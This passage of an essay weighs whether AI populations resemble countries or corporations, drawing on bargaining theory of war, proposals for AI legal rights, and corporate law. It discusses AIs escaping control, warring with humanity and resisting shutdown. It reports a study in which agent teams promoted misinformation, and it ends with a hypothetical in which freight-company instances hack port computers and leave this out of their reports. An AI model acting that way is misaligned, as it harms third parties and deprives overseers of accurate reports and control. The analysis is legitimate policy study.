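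This can only partly replace the old restraint. An owner who can retrain a model can train the refusal out of it, and the constitution requires Claude not to resist retraining. The protection then depends on the engineers and managers who would have to do the retraining, a far smaller group than an army. The constitution covers Claude models for general use, so a specialised model, such as one built for an army, might follow different rules. A plotter could also break an illegal plan into pieces that each look ordinary, and an instance that sees only one piece has little to judge by, though human clerks have had the same difficulty. Outside auditors who can check what a company is training, and who don't report to its chief executive, would address the retraining problem more directly than a better-written constitution.

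### Under whose control?

The American and Chinese governments treat AI as something states own. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

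The two leaders discussed AI as they might discuss missiles or trade, and neither suggested that it was a third party they would have to negotiate with. This is good evidence of how the two governments see AI, though it doesn't prove that either has the control it wants to keep. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that an earlier summit in September had produced plans for a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel would be most useful when a system has acted without orders and its owner needs to convince the other side of that quickly.

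Washington and Beijing can share the goal of keeping AI under human control because each would suffer if the other's AI escaped. But that goal doesn't specify which humans should have control. A dictator with a perfectly obedient automated army would fully meet it, and so would a chief executive whose models were secretly loyal only to that executive. An agreement to prevent one person from taking control in this way would have to cover who may give orders to military AI and who can countermand them. These rules concern each country's internal government, and neither side is likely to want the other to inspect them.

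## War, bargaining and trade between humans and AIs

If the owners of an AI population lost control of it, governments would face a powerful party whose aims might conflict with theirs. Scholars have used theories of war between states to ask whether the two sides would fight and what might stop them. This use of the country comparison borrows more than any other from the study of real countries, so its conclusions depend heavily on whether AIs have the features these theories assume.

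### Why a deal usually beats a war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war, because rational leaders should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30. Both would do better with an even split, or with any other split that gives each side more than $30.

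In the general version, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Side A wins a war with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. A can expect p − a from war and B can expect 1 − p − b, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives A between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has width a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The sides needn't like each other or be equally strong, but they must be able to divide the prize, neither can enjoy gambling, and each must be a unitary actor that can accept an offer.

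Rational leaders may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If both sides in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split gives both that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff or hide its strengths. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and that Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

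### A promise that the stronger side would break

Leaders who agree on the odds of winning can still fight because of a commitment problem, where one side will later be able to gain by breaking the deal. Suppose humanity and an AI population are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets the prize in both, but the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Humanity would have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second, because the AIs are improving.

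If humanity fights now, it can expect 0.8 in each of the two periods, or 1.4 in total after subtracting the costs. If it keeps the peace, the AIs can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the AIs could expect 0.7 from fighting, so they will not leave humanity more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to humanity, so it does better by attacking.

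| Outcome | Humanity's total | The AIs' total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| The best peace for humanity that the AIs would keep to | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| An 80–20 split in both periods | 1.6 | 0.4 |

An 80–20 split in humanity's favour in both periods would be better than war for everyone. But in the second period the AIs would get 0.2 when they could fight for 0.7, so humanity has no reason to believe they would honour the split.

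Fearon explains that a declining state fights because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Humanity attacks here for the same reason, not because it expects the AIs to attack later. Suspicion isn't the cause either, since the numbers stay the same even if the two sides agree on every probability and understand each other's aims perfectly.

Humanity could do better by keeping the peace if the shift in power were small enough to leave its later chance of winning above 0.3, or if war cost each side more than about 0.13 per period. The AIs therefore have a reason to limit their own growth. If they kept humanity's later chance just above 0.3, they could get nearly 0.6 in total, compared with 0.2 from a war. Fearon notes that rising powers in Europe sometimes did something similar, letting their rivals gain territory as compensation to make a preventive attack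 less tempting.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that humans and AIs would be unusually bad at reaching the deals that Fearon describes. He starts from the premise that some future AIs will have aims that conflict with people's, will plan around what people are likely to do, and will be about as powerful as humanity. He says that two such parties will usually make peace unless they disagree about their odds of winning or can't commit to terms, and that both obstacles are especially serious between humans and AIs. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally.

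Goldstein thinks the odds of winning a war between humans and AIs would be hard to estimate. No such war has been fought, scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into a chance of winning one, and nerve gas and germs don't damage computer chips. Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because both sides might be equally unsure, but an official who is certain of winning will see no reason to negotiate. Goldstein adds that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools.

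This premise is reasonable, but it leaves out a human advantage. A developer can test its model as often as it likes, while a country can't run exercises with an enemy's army. The advantage shrinks if the model can tell when it is being tested and holds back.

His argument from power shifts is stronger, and the two-period example shows why. AI models tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and can help build their successors. Fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones because they leave the declining side little time to arm, find allies or negotiate. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. If humans and AIs negotiated over whether AIs may improve themselves, or whether humans may keep an off-switch, any concession would strengthen one side in the next round. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, which give a military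 advantage to whoever holds them, and sees no obvious compromise. But a small enough shift need not cause a war, as the example's threshold of 0.3 shows, and Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

Goldstein's remaining cause of war is a lack of focal points. A focal point is a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If people must all name the same positive number without talking, most will say 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points also help limit wars. A coastline is an obvious place to stop, and so is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects few focal points in a war with AIs, because AIs may have no cities, civilians or prisoners, and their datacenters may be inside human cities.

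Humans and AIs probably wouldn't go to war merely because they had failed to coordinate. Fearon considers this far-fetched for two states, since they could talk, and AIs can talk too. Once fighting had begun, a more serious problem would be humans' lack of leverage. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, and AIs without civilians would have less to gain from a rule against attacking them. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion of publishing a price list for attacks. The list might match each human city with a cluster of computers, so that the AIs would know which computers they would lose by destroying that city.

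### Who would sign for the AIs?

One objection to Goldstein is that AIs have no government, and so couldn't organise a war. Goldstein gives two replies. First, AIs might gradually form a government. They might strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, then set up a police force and collect taxes to pay for it. Second, they may not need a government, because most wars today are civil wars, and poorly coordinated AIs could still fight as guerrillas inside existing states.

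The second reply shows that a war is possible, but it makes the bargaining model less useful. Guerrillas can fight without a government, but peace requires someone who can accept an offer and make the other fighters stop. If one group of instances signs and the rest keep fighting, humanity gains little from the deal. Goldstein thinks his analysis covers everything from a single superintelligent agent to a loose union of different AIs. It fits the single agent well, but it fits the union only if the union can discipline its members, and copies with different instructions may not obey one another.

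Goldstein's proposals would partly supply what is missing. Humans could give AIs territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that disputes would be about a border. Humans could also found a democratic AI state or make AIs citizens of existing democracies, since democracies almost never fight one another.

A territory would give the AIs something to lose in a known place, but it wouldn't contain them, because their weights could also be running elsewhere. Giving them chips and a power supply that humans couldn't cut off would also cause the kind of large shift in power that Goldstein wants to avoid. Whether the democratic proposal would work depends on why democracies keep the peace with one another. If the reason is that voters suffer in wars and can dismiss the leaders who start them, an electorate of copies that don't suffer and tend to vote alike may not restrain its leaders.

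Goldstein also suggests building AIs to different designs to make it harder for them to act together. This would make them worse at fighting a war, but also at keeping a collective promise. A government that prevented AIs from organising would have no organisation to negotiate with.

Goldstein says his model doesn't apply when one side is vastly more powerful. People who step on an ant-hill have no reason to negotiate first. In Fearon's terms, a deal still exists, but it may be worth very little to the weaker side. If humanity had a 1% chance of winning a war, and the AIs' losses from fighting would equal only 0.1% of the prize, the AIs would never need to leave humanity more than 1.1%. At the other extreme, an owner who can easily retrain an AI doesn't have to bargain with it. The model covers the period in between, and the rapid growth that makes power shifts so dangerous could also make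 that period short.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose making peace between humans and AIs more valuable instead of trying to enforce it. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them or their property. Companies already have these rights without being people. The proposal assumes that AIs respond to incentives, but not that they are conscious.

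Salib and Goldstein begin with a game between humans and AIs whose aims conflict. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and each outcome gives both sides a numerical payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, so humans and AIs both attack and each get a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

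In Salib and Goldstein's game, protecting AIs from deletion could stop them from fighting, but the result is fragile. It works if humans put the AIs to work but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, because the AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also expect humans to withdraw the protection because it costs humans money.

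Both sides gain from a contract. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. But courts can enforce a contract for a single vaccine, and the two sides can keep making such contracts. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

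Repetition alone doesn't produce this result. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would rather shoot the other in the back than live in peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't make them safer, because the one who trusts too soon is killed before the next meeting. Salib and Goldstein try to avoid this problem by making peace worth more than a successful shot, but it's unclear whether peace would be worth that much.

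Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship ends, perhaps because the owner replaces the AI. The expected value of all future trades is then 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so no number of trades can bring it to 5,000. For the value to exceed 5,000, the chance of ending must be below 0.06% per trade. These percentages are only illustrative because the payoffs are invented, but an AI that expects to be replaced soon has less reason to protect a trading relationship.

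The scheme can also fail because of fear. Even when peace is the best outcome, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If trade is worth 5,001, it is the better choice only when the chance of the other side attacking is below about 0.1%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein recognise that peace and war are both stable outcomes, and argue that granting AIs legal rights would help by showing them that humans intend to trade.

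Another objection to giving AIs rights is that they could use their earnings to buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make no difference for AIs that humans can reliably control, or for AIs so powerful that they would win anyway. For AIs in between, their model predicts war if AIs have no rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay it. A delay would still be harmful if it gave the AIs time to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve or copy themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose what they do, and threaten them with severe fines.

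This reply relies too much on the prediction of war. In the model, an "attack" by humans includes shutting down or retraining an AI. Companies do both routinely, and no war has followed. Salib and Goldstein would answer that today's AIs are too weak to fight back. But then the most worrying case is an AI that its owner can control now but could not control if it had money and property. They say that such an AI is probably not under control anyway, since it might get resources by persuasion or by escaping. That is possible, but giving it a bank account would make getting them much easier. Their argument is much stronger for AIs that have already shown they can resist shutdown than for AIs in general.

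The proposal would also cost AI companies a lot, because the law now gives them everything their models earn. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company gets most of the benefit of shutting down a model whose aims differ from the company's, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. Companies would therefore probably oppose AI rights even if the public gained from them. Legislators would also have to decide who owns the money when thousands of instances have worked on one contract. Salib and Goldstein mostly treat AIs as a single player, because copies with identical goals may act as one, and they do not settle how to tell one AI from another.

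### What could humans sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every valuable task, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

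An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time in the way Alice is, but it may be short of chips. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible with a limited supply of chips. Any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to search for primes. The AI could therefore gain by paying people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better itself, because their work doesn't use its chips.

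The answer changes if the AI is short of energy. People need energy to live, and an AI more efficient than they are would get more from the same supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with no regard for people would then do best to take the world's energy and let them starve. Whether humans keep their comparative advantage could therefore depend on whether chips or electricity run short first, which could change from year to year.

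Comparative advantage also doesn't show that trading is better than taking, only that it is better than having no dealings at all. The Dutch bought nutmeg from the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, and both sides gained. But in 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the islands, killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people, and ran the nutmeg groves with slave labour. Having something valuable to sell did not protect the islanders, because the company could get it more cheaply by force.

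Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. An AI might be willing to pay for human labour, but to pay less than it costs to keep a human alive, particularly if AI industry has driven up the price of land and power.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is decent evidence about humans, but neither side in these studies could do everything the other did. Trade also didn't prevent war in 1914, even though Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers.

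In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace disputes a claim pessimists often make, that advanced AIs would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning narrow pipes, repairing cracks and keeping other insects off crops. Grace argues that the main obstacle is communication, because people can't explain the job to ants or agree on a price with them. Humans and AIs can talk, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

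Grace is right that being much less capable doesn't make someone useless. But being able to talk isn't enough to produce trade, as the present treatment of AIs shows. People can give an AI detailed instructions and discuss terms with it, but they pay the company that runs it, not the AI. The company controls the AI, so it can get the work without paying it. A powerful AI with similar control over humans might treat them the same way. Humans would be safer if they could refuse to work, or could make seizing what they have difficult or damaging for the AI.

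Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could do the latter by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt the AIs far more than it would hurt people. This would help only if the AIs could not disable the system first and it never went off by mistake.

### A negotiator that the other side can rewind

These arguments rest on the assumption that an AI can negotiate as a state does. When a diplomat rejects an offer, both sides remember it, and the side that made it has revealed what it was willing to concede. But an AI's owner can save the conversation before making an offer and, if the AI refuses, return to that point and make another offer to an instance that has no record of the first.

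Suppose an AI instance will accept any share of a prize above a certain minimum. The owner offers it half, rewinds the instance, and then offers a quarter if it accepted or three-quarters if it refused. By continuing to halve the gap, the owner can find the minimum to within 1% in seven attempts. If the AI were one of the sides in Fearon's $100 example, the owner would learn that the AI would settle for just over $30, leaving the owner nearly $70. Between states, each low offer risks ending the talks or starting a war, but an owner can avoid those risks by rewinding.

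Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which further weakens the AI's bargaining position. If an instance has a 1% chance of accepting a terrible offer, an owner who makes the offer in 300 separate conversations has a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptance. The owner can then keep that conversation and discard the rest.

If its owner can rewind it and repeat an offer, an AI could defend itself by treating every offer as one of many trials and always refusing less than half. Rewinding would then reveal the AI's policy without changing it, and a firm policy helps a negotiator. But the owner could still reword the instructions until some version worked, or retrain the model to accept less.

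It is hard for an AI to know whether anyone is really negotiating with it, because its owner can simulate a peace offer to see how it responds. The owner also controls everything the AI reads, including any evidence that earlier promises were kept. Unlike an ambassador who distrusts the host government and can telephone home, an AI instance may have no independent source to consult. This uncertainty could make people safer, since an AI that sees a chance to attack may suspect a test and hold back, but it may also lead the AI to disbelieve a genuine offer.

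Copying changes how well threats and promises work. An owner who dislikes one instance's terms can negotiate with another, and neither instance can bind the rest to an agreement. Threatening to destroy an instance may achieve little if copies exist elsewhere and the instance cares only that some copies survive. A state can't replace another state's foreign minister with a copy who doesn't remember the earlier talks, and it can't keep a backup copy of itself.

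Most of these weaknesses apply only to AIs that humans control. If an AI population escaped and ran on its own chips, humans could no longer reset it to an earlier state. But they might still have its weights, and could ask their own copy what terms the escaped AIs would accept or how they planned to fight. No state has ever been able to question a copy of its enemy. The copy's answers would become less reliable as the escaped AIs gathered memories it lacked, and might be worthless if those AIs had retrained themselves.

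The bargaining model applies poorly to an AI that its owner can reset to an earlier state, and better to one that has escaped. A controlled AI has little power to make demands, and an escaped one may have no representative, so an official who thinks of AIs as a country might mistakenly wait for a representative to present their demands.

### Would readable minds make promises credible?

Being open to inspection weakens an AI in bargaining, but it might also make the AI easier to trust. States can't see each other's intentions, which is one reason they arm and bluff. If researchers could tell from a model's internal workings whether it intended to keep a promise, they might be able to trust it more than they could any foreign government.

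Reading an AI's mind would help with disagreements about the odds, because the AI could no longer bluff or hide its strengths, but it would not automatically solve the commitment problem. In the two-period example, humanity understands the AIs perfectly and attacks anyway, because it knows the AIs will gain by breaking the deal in the second period. Even if the AIs honestly intend to keep the deal today, humanity would need to know that they will still keep it when they could gain by breaking it.

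AIs might be able to offer this where states cannot. Training could give a model a lasting disposition to keep its word even when breaking it would benefit the model, and every copy would share that disposition. If humans could verify it, they could accept the 80–20 split and both sides would avoid a war. A state's promise often depends on leaders who may lose office, so an AI could be a better partner than a state in this respect.

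However, the AIs of the second period would probably run on a newer model with different weights, so humans would have to check that it had the same disposition and that nobody had since trained it out. Researchers can't yet read models well enough to rely on such a promise, so the prospect of reading AIs' minds justifies funding research but doesn't yet justify signing a treaty. Goldstein lists the difficulty of understanding how AIs reach their decisions among the possible causes of a war.

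Reading would also work in only one direction, because an AI can't look inside a chief executive or a parliament. Humans could promise an AI computing time and then delete the AI. Legal rights could help most here, by making human promises harder to break. A company might place what it owes an AI with an independent trustee, and a court could order the payment even if the company tried to back out. A parliament could still repeal the law, and the AI would need a way to check that the trustee existed.

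Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad rights to privacy, because uncertainty about the other side's strength can lead to war. That makes sense for safety, but a trading partner who can read an AI's thoughts also learns the lowest price the AI will accept, and can take nearly all the gains from trade. The AI would then have little to lose by fighting. An independent inspector could check for dangerous plans without telling the trading partner what that price is.

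While owners keep control, the bargaining model fits the governments that own or command AIs better than it fits the AIs. A rival state could take humanity's place in the two-period example. If it expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 because another country's AI is improving, it has the same reason to attack first, whatever the AI wants. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop that country from developing nuclear weapons. But unlike an AI, a state remembers past negotiations and has a government that can sign an agreement. Governments that fear AI will shift the balance of power could reduce the danger by agreeing to limit how fast their systems improve, provided each could check that the others were complying.

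## AI as a corporation

Governments would make an agreement to limit how fast AI improves, but companies would own most of the systems it covered. Governments have centuries of experience with companies, and some writers think a corporation is a better model for AI than a country.

Writers who compare AI to corporations make two different claims: that corporations are already artificial agents, so we can learn about AI from their history, and that a large body of AI workers will behave like a firm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the history of corporations could be useful even if AI workers organise themselves in ways no firm ever has.

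### Artificial agents since Hobbes

A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applies this definition to companies. He points out that a corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. It can also own property, sign contracts and face prosecution. He considers a large corporation a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

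The science fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) argues that whatever a company sells, it must bring in revenue or it will go bankrupt or be taken over by a competitor. Nearly every company therefore pursues money and replaces employees, even chief executives, who get in the way. According to Boing Boing (2017), the writers Ted Chiang and Cory Doctorow also see corporations as slow AIs.

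Kuipers and Stross both used the comparison between AI and corporations to turn attention away from AI and towards companies. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and Stross saw little sign that human-like AI was coming. Stross's forecast has held up poorly, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

The political theorist David Runciman traces the idea back to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an "Artificiall Man" that people build to protect themselves. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) groups states, corporations and AIs together as artificial agents that people make for their own convenience and may not be able to control. Runciman does not call Hobbes's state an AI, because Hobbes never credited it with any intelligence. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would work even with a fool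 in charge.

We can learn a good deal from the history of states and corporations about agents that are stronger and longer-lived than people, but much less about agents that can outthink their supervisors. A bank regulator, for example, may have fewer staff than the bank, but its staff are roughly as clever as the bankers.

Runciman puts countries and corporations in the same class, so his classification doesn't show which of them AI resembles more. For a government, the most important difference between the two is that a corporation is subject to a state, which grants its charter and can dissolve it through its courts. An AI population is also subject to a state as long as its owner obeys some government's law.

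### How a firm can do what nobody in it wants

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has said that corporations consist of people but often pursue goals that are not a simple average of what those people want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how this can happen even when everyone is honest and votes sensibly.

Suppose a company's policy is to sell a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

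| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Should the company sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, under its policy |

List and Pettit proved that a group generally can't keep its views consistent if it settles each question only by counting members' opinions on that question. It needs some other procedure, which may produce a view that no member holds. A company might, for example, sell a product that all three of its directors think it shouldn't. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) concludes that some organisations are agents in their own right, and suggests thinking of them as AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

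An AI can also acquire aims that nobody chose, but the example of the company doesn't establish this. The company's odd decision comes from combining several people's views, whereas a model's unwanted aims come from training. List makes the related point that people make up a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist. The evidence about AI has to come from AI itself, such as the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The remedies also differ. The directors could fix their problem in an afternoon by voting on the sale itself, but a developer has to find the unwanted aim and train it out.

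People have lived for centuries with corporations, which are powerful artificial agents. Corporations have done terrible things, but law and competition have mostly kept them within bounds, so one might also hope that the same methods will work for AI.

This hope depends partly on features of firms that AI populations lack. Firms need employees, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to American regulators in 2015 about its unreliable tests, and the company closed three years later. An AI instance that objects to its work usually has nobody outside to write to, and its owner can end the session.

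Firms are also slow, yet the law still lags behind them. Stross notes that Europe's highest court did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until 2017, eight years after the company was founded. An AI workforce running at ten times human speed could do 80 years' work in that time. Stross also describes regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Regulators of a complicated technology have to hire people who understand it, and most of those people come from the industry. Governments will have the same difficulty regulating AI companies.

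### A firm that can copy its best people

The other claim is that AI workers will behave like a firm. Its fullest statement is *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management. He puts the chance that his description is roughly right at only 25%.

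Patel's main point is that a company could copy any worker, including that worker's skill and judgement. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. It could also copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. A central AI would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel thinks this AI's decisions would be so valuable that it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power to run it.

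Human firms can't copy themselves. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that people are not interchangeable parts. Runciman considers replicability the most important difference between modern states and corporations and older ones, but he means a different kind of copying. A government can copy another country's company law fairly easily, and thousands of businesses can then register under it, but they don't get copies of that country's best engineers.

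Copying a star manager may be less useful than Patel expects. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating their rivals in any year, about one of them would do so ten years running by luck, and copies of that manager would still have only an even chance the next year. A company could reduce the risk of mistaking luck for skill by testing an AI manager on hundreds of past decisions before copying it, which it can't do with a person. But the copies would still share the original's blind spots, and a firm with 30,000 identical managers would have nobody in a position to notice them.

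Patel also expects these firms to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's, because copies would all work for the company's bottom line. But he thinks the problem would get worse between the company and its shareholders, because the AIs running it would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

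An experiment on teams of AI agents partly supports him, though not in a reassuring way. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two were software jobs, one of which was to choose news articles to maximise views when the false articles attracted more readers.

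With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting jobs, ethics was scored against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. People also rated a sample of the consulting proposals without knowing their source. They gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more jobs, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap.

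The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful plans without considering the harm, while an agent doing the whole job always reasoned about ethics. Agents that objected had little effect because the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced news-ranking program approved another agent's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible.

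The teams did serve the bottom line, as Patel predicts, but they neglected other things their developer wanted. Human firms fail similarly when each department assumes another is checking. The comparison supports an inference about AI teams here because they also divide jobs into narrow parts, which can hide the harm from whoever does each part.

The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and nearly vanished in a job about treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news articles. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. Developers therefore need to test their models in teams, because a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group.

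### Whom can a court punish?

Much of corporate law applies directly to AI, because the owner of an AI population is usually an actual corporation, with a charter, shareholders and a bank account. Courts can make it pay damages, open its records or shut down, and if it does business in thirty countries, it may have to answer to courts in all of them. But large corporations have ways to resist. Kuipers observes that they negotiate as equals with many states and keep their headquarters where the law suits them, and the East India Company even raised an army.

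The law has more trouble when nobody can tell which AI did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the instances no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

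Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace each of its contracts and payments to a human owner. It would also hold the money and computing power that its AIs needed for their own aims. The AIs would lose those resources if the A-corp had to pay damages, which would give them a reason to obey the law and keep out AIs with different aims. Current law is often an obstacle. Delaware, for example, where many American companies register, requires directors to be human. The law professor Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban businesses run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mainly for crime.

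The A-corp would give courts something to seize, which is an improvement on instances that vanish when the job is done. But a fine deters AIs only if they need the money and can't easily steal more. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go broke and leave the well-run ones standing, but a badly run one could do great harm first, for example by releasing a virus. People already use dummy companies to hide who is responsible, as Kuipers notes, and AIs could set them up much faster.

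Even when a court knows which organisation caused a harm, it may find no person to blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. To avoid such gaps in responsibility with AI, List would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if their designers had made them capable of moral reasoning or somebody had agreed to accept liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the moral requirement is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI's quality. It adds that agreements to accept liability could plausibly fill the gaps only if they relied on separately justified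 judgements of group responsibility.

A simpler rule would make the owner pay for any harm, with or without fault, as the law often does for people who keep tigers or use explosives. This would work for ordinary accidents but would work badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

### One harmful population, two advisers

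Suppose a Dutch freight company owns a model's weights and runs two million instances of it, with instructions to keep deliveries on time. The instances discover that rivals' cargo is delaying the company's. They begin breaking into port computers across Europe to move that cargo to the back of the queue, and they leave this out of their reports. Nobody at the company ordered the break-ins or knows about them.

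The Dutch government asks two advisers what to do. One thinks of the instances as a hostile country and proposes to deter, negotiate with and contain them. The other thinks of them as a misbehaving corporation and proposes to audit it, sue it, replace its management and, as a last resort, revoke its charter.

| Step | While the company controls the instances | Once copies run beyond its control |
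|---|---|---|
| Deter | Works on the company, which has money to lose | Works only if the copies want something the government can threaten |
| Negotiate | Possible with the company, and unnecessary with the instances | Possible in principle, but perhaps nobody can speak for all the copies |
| Contain | Available: disconnect the company's datacenters | Partly available: large clusters are easier to find than small ones |
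| Audit | Available, and more thorough than in a human firm | Limited to the company's records and its own copy of the weights |
| Sue | Available, but slow | Available against the company, but doesn't stop the copies |
| Replace management | Available, but leaves the weights unchanged | Has no effect on the copies |
| Revoke the charter | Available, but somebody inherits the weights | Has no effect on the copies |

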